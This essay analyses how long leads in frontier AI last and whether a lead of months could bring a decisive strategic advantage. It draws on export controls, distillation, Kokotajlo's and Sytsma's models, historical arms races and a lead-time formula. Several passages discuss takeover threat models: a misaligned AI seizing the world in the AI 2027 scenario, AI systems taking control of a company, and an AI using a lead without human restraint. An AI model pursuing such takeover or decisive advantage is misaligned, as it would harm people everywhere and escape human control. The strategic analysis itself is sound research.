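- Renting. The law covers the sale of chips but not their use from a distance, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.
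- Licensed sales. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Eighteen of the world's twenty largest AI computing clusters relied mainly on chips of that generation at the time.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their chip shortage in the short term, while China keeps developing its own chips regardless.

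People disagree about what the controls have achieved. An article in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale, because three years of tightening restrictions did not open a lasting gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls them "incredibly successful" and argues that Chinese companies have kept up only by evading them and by distilling American models. A short lag fits both views, because nobody can observe how short it would have been without controls. There are signs that the shortage hurts Chinese companies. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

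Anthropic thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but its claim is plausible. The rough calculation above also gives a lag of one to two years for a follower with a tenth of the computing power and no access to the leader's models. But enforcement would have to be nearly perfect, and the controls would encourage China to make more of its own chips.

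### Keeping the model out of reach

Closing a few thousand accounts is not enough to stop distillation. CNAS describes networks that replace every blocked account with a new one, including one network with more than 20,000 accounts. Many customers also use American models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promise not to show the developer what their customers ask. A follower that spreads its questions over several services may not look suspicious to any of them.

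Some access is legal. The Atlantic Council explains that a Chinese company under US restrictions can go through a subsidiary in Singapore that isn't restricted. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a follower can also buy other people's conversations with a model, so it never has to contact the developer. Once one Chinese company has learned from an American model, others can distil that company's model.

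A company could lengthen the lag by withholding its best model from the public. If it used a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and followers needed five months after the release to catch up, the lag would be eleven months. But the company would lose six months of sales of that model, and its closest rival might release an equally good model in the meantime.

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, and open-weight models caught up after about the usual lag. Withholding a model seems to gain little time unless every company with a similar model also withholds theirs.

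### Could one project pull ahead by hoarding ideas?

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that a single project wouldn't have to discover more ideas than the rest of the world to get far ahead. In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use all the published ideas plus its own secrets. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more.

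Suppose there are 1,000 published ideas at the start. The leader finds 20 new ideas a year and keeps them secret. Three followers find 10 each and also keep them secret, while everyone else together publishes 90 a year. After five years the leader knows 1,550 ideas and each follower knows 1,500, even though the rest of the world together finds 120 ideas a year, six times as many as the leader.

| Project | Published ideas | Own secrets | Total |
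|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,450 | 100 | 1,550 |
| Each of the three followers | 1,450 | 50 | 1,500 |
| A project without secrets | 1,450 | 0 | 1,450 |

Each follower gains 100 ideas a year, 90 public ones and 10 of its own, so it needs six months to reach the leader's present total. The leader's margin grows by 10 ideas a year. It would grow faster if, as Kokotajlo expects, having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones.

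Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The argument had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose that AI makes everyone in the example ten times faster. Each follower now gains 1,000 ideas a year, so it can make up the missing 50 in 18 days instead of six months. The leader's margin grows by 100 ideas a year, but the leader needs a margin of 500 to be six months ahead again, and that takes another four and a half years.

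The lead shrinks because most of the leader's ideas come from the public pool, and that pool speeds up everyone. If all projects kept everything secret, the lag would stay the same, as it does for Gan's two developers. Kokotajlo still thought a company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the important research when the acceleration began, though the leader in the example does only a seventh.

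It's unclear how much the shrinking of the lead matters. When a reader asked whether an advantage might depend on the number of ideas rather than on time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." The leader's 50 extra ideas are as useful as before for a weapon it can use immediately, such as a hacking program, but a lead of 18 days is worth very little for a weapon that takes a year to build.

The model also assumes that the leader can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo admits that Britain failed to do this during the Industrial Revolution, when spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out its designs. But secrets are harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company, and Kokotajlo expects research to speed up far more than spying, which still depends on people. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

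The atomic bomb is a poor guide here because the Soviet Union needed uranium and plutonium as well as information. Distillation is a greater problem for Kokotajlo's argument. It extracts some of a company's knowledge through the product the company sells. Software can do most of this work, so such leaks could speed up along with AI progress.

A company could avoid that by selling nothing, but then its rivals would have sales revenue to spend on chips and it would not. Kokotajlo answers that investors or a rich parent company can support a project for years. Google's parent company did this for the AI laboratory DeepMind, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year in 2019. Frontier AI has become much more expensive since then, so a company may need government support to go without customers for long.

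The followers could also form a coalition and pool their ideas. In the example, if none of their secrets were the same, all three together would have 1,600 ideas, 50 more than the leader, while two would only match the leader. Kokotajlo doubts that such coalitions will form easily, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If one did form, it would in effect be a single project and might gain a decisive advantage itself. But the Chinese companies already share a good deal without a formal coalition, since they publish the weights of many of their models and can learn from one another's, though the leader can learn from those models too.

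### Leads that fade and leads that grow

An economic model by the same RAND researcher shows more generally when a lead should disappear. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, imagines two groups of countries, one of which is ahead in the quality of its AI and in how widely it uses AI. If there are enough chips and the leader's initial advantages have worn off, two equations describe what happens next:

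- yearly change in the quality gap = −*a* × quality gap + *b* × usage gap
- yearly change in the usage gap = −*c* × usage gap + *d* × quality gap

Here *a* and *c* measure how quickly the two gaps would close by themselves as the follower copies the technology and adopts it. The other two numbers measure how much each gap widens the other, since wider use provides data that improves the AI (*b*) and better AI attracts more users (*d*). When *a* and *c* are positive, the lead fades if *a* × *c* is greater than *b* × *d* and grows otherwise.

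In one of Sytsma's scenarios, both gaps close at 25 percent a year, *b* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.1. The lead fades because the product of the two closing rates, 0.0625, is greater than the product of *b* and *d*, 0.005. In another, both gaps close at 20 percent a year, but *b* and *d* are both 0.9. The lead grows even though the follower copies quickly, because 0.04 is much less than 0.81.

A lead can grow in two other ways. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, *a* becomes negative, so the quality gap widens without any help from users. If chips are scarce, the leader can spend its higher income on more of them, so the scarcity mainly holds back the follower.

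Sytsma ran the full model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that in 40 to 60 percent of the runs, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years and the gap was still widening. In 96 percent of those runs, better AI was speeding up the leader's research.

These percentages are weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is. Sytsma randomly picked the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself, from shrinking at 30 percent a year to growing at 50 percent. Five-eighths of that range is growth, so most of the runs began with a lead that reinforced itself. The upper limit depends on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would remain exclusive after others had copied what they could, but nobody knows how much a leader can keep from its followers.

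The model also tracks income over many years, not weapons. When AI accelerated research, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years, although some runs took only three. Still, the model suggests that a follower should act early. Even when the leader's income was already five times the follower's, slowing the leader's research and restricting its growth prevented dominance in over 90 percent of the cases that did not depend on AI-accelerated research, but in only 12 percent of those that did.

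### What is visible in 2026

Distillation and cheaper training shorten the lag, while the American advantage in chips lengthens it. All three effects are visible now, and each could be strong even though the lag has stayed at several months, because they work against each other. If one of them suddenly stopped, for example because American companies found a reliable way to block distillation, the lag could change considerably within a year or two.

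The lag may also rise and fall without changing in the long run. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company makes an important advance and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. A long lag just after such an advance is therefore weak evidence that the leader is building a lasting lead.

Leads of 12 to 24 months, large stocks of secret ideas and economies that move permanently ahead of others are still projections. Most depend on AI speeding up the leader's research more than the followers'. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive for competition, and expected that to change within a few years. Frontier capabilities have since improved faster than their earlier trend. But the lag in time will grow only if followers get less help from AI than the leader did at the same level.

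The followers seem to get plenty of help from AI in their research so far. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and Anthropic complains that Chinese companies use American models for research as well as for distillation. If the leading American companies all kept their best models to themselves, the followers could no longer use those models for research or distil them. The lag might then grow to a year or more, and outsiders would have trouble noticing, because public benchmarks cover only models that testers can access.

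## How much progress fits into a lead of a few months?

Weapons rarely change much in five months. But if AI made technology advance a hundred times as fast, five months would bring more than 40 years of ordinary progress. The argument that a short lead could be decisive depends on whether weapons development would speed up that much, or only the development of the AI models that help design weapons.

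### Takeoff and lag

Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. He compared the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the lag between the leading project and the next one.

If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly complete it before anyone else has begun. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be far enough ahead to overpower the others. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

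If takeoff lasted four weeks, a leader five months ahead would finish it four months before the follower started. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, a follower six months behind had covered less than a third of the scale when the leader reached the top. If takeoff took ten years at a steady pace, a five-month lag would equal only 4 percent of the total progress.

Bostrom made a table of past races for strategic technologies to see how long such lags tend to be. These are the first two finishers in five of those races.

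| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb (test) | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
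| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads (deployed) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

Some of the short lags depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was a less powerful design, and the Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one until November 1955. The first American spaceflight lasted 15 minutes and didn't reach orbit. The United States took ten months to match the Soviet orbital flight.

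Lags of weeks to years are about as long as a moderate takeoff, Bostrom's middle case, so they don't show whether a lead would be decisive in that case. Bostrom thought globalisation and better surveillance might shorten lags, but that lags were unlikely to disappear unless projects coordinated, because one project will usually happen to have better people or ideas.

None of these leads brought anyone world domination. Bostrom argues that an equally short lead could matter far more if the leader's AI became superhuman during that time. Kokotajlo tried to estimate how much a lead of a few months is worth when progress is merely fast, a question Bostrom's argument leaves open.

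### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument starts from a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even on that forecast, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world.

The historical premise is that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country of the day could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo expresses this in Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning:

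chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A lead of 400 points means a 91 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 800 points means 99 percent. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and Poland at least 400 points stronger than Luxembourg. The Axis powers of 1941 were perhaps 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15 percent chance of winning. Kokotajlo thinks that if all of Germany had travelled from 1939 back to 1910, it would have been about 400 points stronger than the whole world.

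Kokotajlo's main example is warships. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later, and this continued through HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one new ship could have beaten all the old ones together. Fighter planes 30 years newer than their opponents would run out of ammunition before they lost a fight. On land, any great power of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

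On this view, no great power conquered the world because none got 30 years ahead of the others. But if technology advances ten times as fast, 30 years of progress takes three years, and at a hundred times the pace it takes less than four months.

| Speed-up | Lead equivalent to 30 years | What 5 months are worth | What 12 months are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 5 months | 1 year |
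| 2 times | 15 years | 10 months | 2 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| 30 times | 1 year | 12½ years | 30 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 42 years | 100 years |

Open-weight models have recently lagged by four to seven months. For that lag to equal 30 years of normal progress, technology would have to advance 50 to 90 times as fast as normal, which is in the upper half of Christiano's range.

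Kokotajlo's own scenario gives the leader a larger advantage. The leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries, and the front-runner is a year ahead. Spying, leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months bring as much of it as 15 to 150 years at the normal pace. This requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, however. With a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months would bring only 5 to 50 years of progress.

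In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a leader could easily keep its lead while everyone accelerated, because the argument about hoarding ideas was wrong. Keeping a three-year lead during that acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century. But Kokotajlo still held that a lead of months could amount to decades of progress at the earlier pace, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common.

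The review calls the conversion a "plausible conjecture". A 30-year lead was probably not enough for world domination for much of human history, but probably became enough with the Industrial Revolution. So the required lead may shrink in proportion as progress speeds up. The history fits that idea, but it would also fit a required lead that shrinks much more slowly than progress accelerates. Kokotajlo told a commenter that he would welcome data confirming that the two move in step, but he offered none.

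### Would 30 years be enough?

Kokotajlo's ratings are guesses, since countries from different decades never fight one another. They also give only the chance of winning a war, not the losses it would involve or how long the victory would last.

The claim about ships is exaggerated. HMS Dreadnought carried about 800 shells for its main guns. At the Battle of Jutland, ten years after its launch, only about 3 percent of the heavy shells hit anything. At that rate the ship would have hit its targets 24 times before it ran out of shells, which might have sunk a few older battleships but not the dozens that existed. Better technology let each ship do more, but a navy still needed many ships.

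Rivals also caught up long before 30 years had passed. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in November 1859, and Britain launched a larger and better one in December 1860. Germany's first dreadnought entered service three years after Britain's. These ships made older ones obsolete, but they didn't give France or Britain command of the sea for long.

The time-travelling Germany would have had trouble with supplies, so the result would have depended on fuel as well as tanks. Germany imported most of its oil in 1939, and the world produced only about a sixth as much oil in 1910 as in 1939. The German army might have seized enough in Romania and Russia before its reserves ran out.

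Still, this Germany would have had a great advantage that an AI leader would lack, because it would have brought its factories, trained crews and thousands of finished aircraft with it. A country that used AI to get 30 years ahead within months would have the new designs, but it would still rely mostly on its existing factories and weapons. It would also still have to buy materials and parts from abroad, perhaps from the countries it wanted to defeat.

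Winning quickly is also easier than settling a conflict. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, it had a technological lead of decades, since many of the Taliban's weapons dated from the Soviet war there, which ended in 1989. The Taliban government fell in about two months, but the Taliban were back in power twenty years later.

Finally, the premise is about great powers. With weapons from 30 years in the future, Luxembourg could probably have defended itself very well, but it would have had too few soldiers to occupy Germany, and an AI company has even fewer. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do the same.

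Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government, because it could gain control of it through lobbying and activism aided by its technology. Most likely, AI systems would already have taken control of the company. Small groups have captured large states before. But the company would need a lead in persuasion and political judgement, and nobody knows how to convert that into years of military progress.

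### If only design speeds up

Kokotajlo's conversion assumes that everything a country needs for war speeds up equally. The Industrial Revolution brought mines, railways and machine tools along with new ideas, but AI might speed up research much more than construction.

Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with four for research and design and six for testing and production. If AI makes research and design ten times as fast, the weapon still takes 6.4 years, so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. Making research and design a hundred times as fast would save only about four more months. At 1.6 times the normal pace, fitting in 30 years of normal progress would take a lead of 19 years, far longer than any lag between AI developers. For a hacking program, almost all the work is design, so nearly the full speed-up would apply.

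If design were fast but construction slow, the leader's weapon might also be out of date by the time it was finished. During the six years the leader spent testing and producing it, researchers working at ten times the normal pace would make 60 years' worth of progress. Defenders whose AI was five months behind would understand the original design five months after the leader did, and would then have more than five years to prepare for it.

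*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes an extreme case of this mismatch, in which by 2030 AI makes submarine-detection technology advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the world would have the sensors it would otherwise have had in 2130.

The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. The submarines deter attack only as long as nobody can find them, and the last should retire in the early 2080s. In the scenario, before the last submarine had made its first patrol, detection technology would be about 50 years beyond what planners had expected for that date.

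The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, but researchers are working on parts of it. They have long tried to use AI to separate a submarine's faint magnetic trace from background noise. AI may also help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical at sea. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026. Three NATO countries and Russia depend on hidden submarines for nuclear deterrence.

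At ten times the normal pace, a five-month lead would put the leader about four years ahead in the science of detection. That might be enough to design a sensor network that could find submarines. But the leader would still have to build the network, spread it across the oceans and then find nearly all the enemy submarines at about the same time, since a single survivor could destroy many cities.

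The defenders couldn't replace their submarines in time, but decoys, jamming or more mobile missiles on land could restore much of the deterrent. A leader would therefore gain most from a weapon it could build quickly and that threatened something its enemies could neither replace nor protect by cheaper means.

Militaries may also be slow to use the technology they have. National security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Such delays could waste much of a short lead, although they would slow the defenders too.

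Slightly better planning might give one side a military advantage without any new equipment. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps, moves that look attractive unless one thinks far enough ahead. If one side's AI can reliably plan eight moves ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps that the second cannot recognise. The advantage would appear suddenly, once the better AI could plan deep enough. The example is theoretical, but it shows why converting a lead into years of average progress can understate its effect as well as overstate it.

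### How much AI is speeding up

The best direct evidence suggests that AI progress at one leading company is about twice as fast as it used to be. That is far short of a tenfold speedup, but AI that improves AI could raise the pace further.

The evaluation group METR studied the pace of AI progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026, with access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

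Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers. METR also thought that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it might soon reach this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

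However, the doubling may have happened only once. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents could not yet help much with research then. The similar speedup in the progress of Anthropic's models in late 2025 may therefore have come from the same training method, a year later.

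How much progress fits into a lead of a few months depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the new training method caused a single doubling, five months now bring as much AI progress as ten months did before, and the pace may stay there. If AI caused the doubling and better AI causes the next one, just over two more doublings would make progress ten times as fast as it was before.

A more dramatic figure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested 13 models released since 2022 on a fixed sample of its own code.

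METR analysed the numbers two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast. In the usual units, a fall of 0.022 means that a model typically gives the correct next fragment of text about 2 percent more probability than its predecessor a year earlier, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17 percent more.

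At the new rate, a five-month lag equals nearly three years of the earlier progress in pretraining. That earlier progress is a poor basis for a conversion like Kokotajlo's, because there was so little of it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because of better training after pretraining.

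*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection to relying on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Progress could therefore be fast while the loss hardly moved, and a sudden drop in the loss need not mean that overall ability is improving seven times as fast.

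The drop may also result from a backlog. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the spring's change of pace as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spreading the fall since February over those two years as well gives an average of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

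The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, partly because the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz mentions this concern but doubts it. Even if the curve is accurate, it describes only one company's models on one kind of text.

None of these figures measures progress in weapons. A model that predicts code better may write better programs, including hacking programs, so the improvement can produce a better weapon almost immediately. A better submarine detector also requires materials, prototypes and trials at sea, and those trials may take just as long even if AI models improve twice as fast.

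Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and no sound way to project its effect. They quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, a tenfold speed-up. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom they also quote, warn that AI could slow science if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and researchers keep those theories longer. A 10- to 100-fold speed-up in military technology is therefore still an assumption, even though AI research itself has clearly accelerated.

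### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The main historical counterexample is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. By Kokotajlo's conversion, a four-year lead is equivalent to about five months at ten times the normal pace of progress, which is close to the usual lag of open-weight models. Yet the monopoly did not settle the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

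One reason is that the United States had few bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had about 170 only at the end of 1949, after the monopoly had ended. The early bombs were also hard to use. About 39 people needed two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only some 30 American bombers could carry them. These planes needed bases in places such as Britain or Egypt to reach most Soviet targets.

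In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it doubted that the bombs would be decisive even if nearly all the planes got through. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

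The American nuclear monopoly also shows how much depends on whether production speeds up along with research. If the whole weapons industry had worked ten times as fast, the United States could have had well over a hundred bombs within five months. At the actual pace of production, it would have had only two bombs if the Soviet Union had tested one five months after the first American test.

A lead of a few months is more worrying when the weapon is a hacking program or a virus, because neither needs a factory. The leader could have the equivalent of a full stockpile on the first day, but it would still have to find targets whose loss would end the conflict.

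People who think the monopoly could have been decisive reply that it was too short, or that the United States wasted it. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. If that had been right, the monopoly would have lasted eight years instead of four. By the end of 1953, the United States had more than 1,100 nuclear weapons, had tested a hydrogen bomb and had many bombers that could reach the Soviet Union from North America. An attack with those forces could have done far more damage than the one Harmon's committee assessed.

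The United States could also have taken more advantage of its four-year lead. After the war, many scientists left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and the government shut down one of its three plutonium reactors for two years to preserve it. A determined effort might have produced hundreds of bombs by 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. Kokotajlo also thinks history could quite easily have led to one man ruling the world in the twentieth century.

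This reply is plausible for a monopoly of eight years, but weaker for the four that the United States had. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs to back a threat, and the Soviet Union might have responded by invading Western Europe. Carrying out the threat would have meant killing huge numbers of civilians in a country that had been an ally two years earlier, which most American leaders were unwilling to do. A misaligned AI might not share that reluctance, so American restraint is little evidence of how such an AI would use a lead.

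Seven weeks before the first Soviet atomic test, American intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union was probably about four years from having a bomb. A leader in AI may be just as wrong about its rivals, particularly if they keep their best models secret, and an error of a few months could be as long as its whole lead.

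## How can the lead a technology needs be calculated?

A leader wins with a new weapon only if it can build the weapon and finish using it before the defenders have a countermeasure in place. Its lead in AI is one of five quantities that determine whether it can, and often not the most important one. The simple model below illustrates how these quantities combine, and does not come from a published source.

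Time starts when the leader's AI can design the technology. The five quantities, all in months, are:

- *a*, the time the leader needs to field the technology, including testing, production and getting it into position
- *u*, the time the leader has to use it to settle the conflict
- *L*, the lag of the defenders' AI
- *n*, the date when the defenders learn of the threat or foresee it
- *d*, the time they then need to field a countermeasure, from the first design to the last installation

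The defenders can start once they know of the threat and their AI is good enough to design an answer to it. They therefore start at *L* or *n*, whichever is later, and finish *d* months after that. The leader finishes after *a* + *u* months. The technology can be decisive only if:

*a* + *u* < (the later of *L* and *n*) + *d*

If the defenders learn of the threat early, only their AI delays them, and the leader needs a lead of more than *a* + *u* − *d*.

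Suppose the leader needs five months to field a weapon and one month to win with it, while the defenders need four months to field a countermeasure. The lead must be longer than 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 months. If the defenders' AI is five months behind, they finish the countermeasure in month 9, three months too late. If it is one month behind, they finish in month 5, with a month to spare. But if defenders who are one month behind don't hear of the weapon until month 3, they finish in month 7, and the leader can win.

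The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A leader that meets it may still lose if the weapon doesn't work as planned or the victim retaliates with weapons it already has. Some conflicts also take longer to settle than any lead lasts. During its atomic monopoly, the United States had so few bombs that *u* was probably longer than the time available. Defenders who finish in time against one weapon still have to start over against the next.

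### Three cases with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are made up to show how differently the same formula can turn out. All are in months.

| | Hacking program | Robot force | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader fields the weapon (*a*) | ½ | 24 | 6 |
| Leader uses it (*u*) | ½ | 3 | 6 |
| Defenders field a countermeasure (*d*) | 3 | 18 | 36 |
| **Lead the leader needs** | none | more than 9 | none |
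| *d* if the defenders prepare early | ½ | 12 | 6 |
| **Lead the leader then needs** | more than ½ | more than 15 | more than 6 |

The hacking program exploits a flaw in software that the enemy's armed forces use. The leader needs two weeks to prepare the attack and another two weeks to win a small war while the enemy's networks are down. The defenders need three months to install a patch on all their machines. In months, the formula gives ½ + ½ − 3 = −2, and a negative result means that the leader needs no lead. Even defenders with equally good AI who learned of the flaw on the first day would finish patching two months after the leader had won.

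If the defenders had already set up a system that could patch every machine within two weeks, the leader would need a lead of more than two weeks. The leader would also need a longer lead if fixing the flaw took less AI ability than exploiting it. If the defenders' AI could find and fix such flaws four months before it could build the attack, they could start four months earlier, and the leader would need a lead of more than two months even if patching still took three months. If the defenders had both advantages, the leader would need a lead of more than four and a half months, which is near the lower end of the recent lag of open-weight models.

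But an easier countermeasure helps the defenders only if they are already looking for flaws. If they wait for the attack to begin, they start in the third week and need three more months, however good their AI is.

The leader needs 24 months to build the robot force from scratch and would win 3 months after that. The defenders need 18 months to build enough interceptors and robots of their own. The leader therefore needs a lead of more than 24 + 3 − 18 = 9 months. If the defenders' AI is five months behind and they notice the new factories in month 6, they finish in month 24, three months before the leader would have won.

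The leader would not need a lead in AI if it could hide the construction for more than nine months, but a robot army would be hard to hide because building one takes a lot of room. Defenders who discovered the construction could also bomb the factories or stop selling the leader parts. The formula leaves out these responses, either of which would lengthen *a*.

If the defenders already have some suitable factories and need only a year, the required lead grows to more than 15 months. It grows by the same amount if their interceptors are simple enough for AI six months less advanced than the robot army requires. If both are true, the leader would have to be 21 months ahead.

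In the virus example, the defence is a new kind of air filter. The defenders' AI has to design it and people have to install it in every building, which together take three years. The leader needs six months to produce the virus and six more for it to spread. Even with no lead, the leader would finish two years before the defenders.

If the defenders had already fitted every building with ventilation that accepts the new filter, installing it might take six months, and the leader would need a lead longer than that. If an existing filter were good enough, the lag between the two sides' AI would not matter, because nobody would need AI to design the defence. The defenders could start at any time, but to be safe they would have to start at least two years before anyone could design the virus, when it might be hard to persuade people to pay for the defence.

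As long as the defenders know of the threat, installing the countermeasure a month sooner helps them as much as shortening the lag by a month. A hospital or a government can reduce its own delays, though it can do little about the lag.

### What happens when AI speeds things up

If AI made everything ten times as fast on both sides, *a*, *u* and *d* would all shrink to a tenth, and so would the required lead. In the robot example, nine months would become 27 days. Kokotajlo makes this assumption when converting months into decades. If AI sped up only design, the leader would still need nearly nine months, since most of the work on both sides is construction.

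The two sides might also not speed up equally. While the defenders' AI is behind, it may shorten *d* by less than the leader's AI shortens *a*. If the leader cut its two years of construction by half and the defenders cut their 18 months by only a third, both would take 12 months, and the required lead would fall from nine months to three. A lag can therefore make the defenders both start later and work more slowly.

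### Is six months too much?

In July 2025, Kokotajlo and another researcher, Tom Davidson, disagreed about a lead of six months. The disagreement arose from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI takes over the world and kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that in the scenario the attacker's technology advances rapidly while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

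In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, and that a rival company with a friendly AI could put the countermeasures in place fast enough. But he thought six months was "probably too big of a lead" for the rival to make up. Davidson replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because rolling out physical infrastructure would take years, as would an AI takeover.

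Davidson's reply is about *a*. If the attacker needs three years to build what a takeover requires, defenders who start six months late still have two and a half years. That may well be enough, but it depends on *d*, which could also be years if the defence is physical. Long construction times protect the defenders only if the attacker has more to build than they do. If the attacker needs 36 months, defenders who need 24 can start up to a year late. Defenders who need 33 can start only three months late, so a six-month lead would be enough for the attacker, as Kokotajlo says.

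Kokotajlo's reasons concern the other quantities. The stronger AI might think of a strategy that the defenders' AI had missed, in which case *n* would come too late. It might also undermine their countermeasures, which would lengthen *d*. Kokotajlo would have been more optimistic if several American companies had stayed within three months of the frontier. But Kokotajlo expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than three months, so *L* would be longer for the AI that people could rely on.

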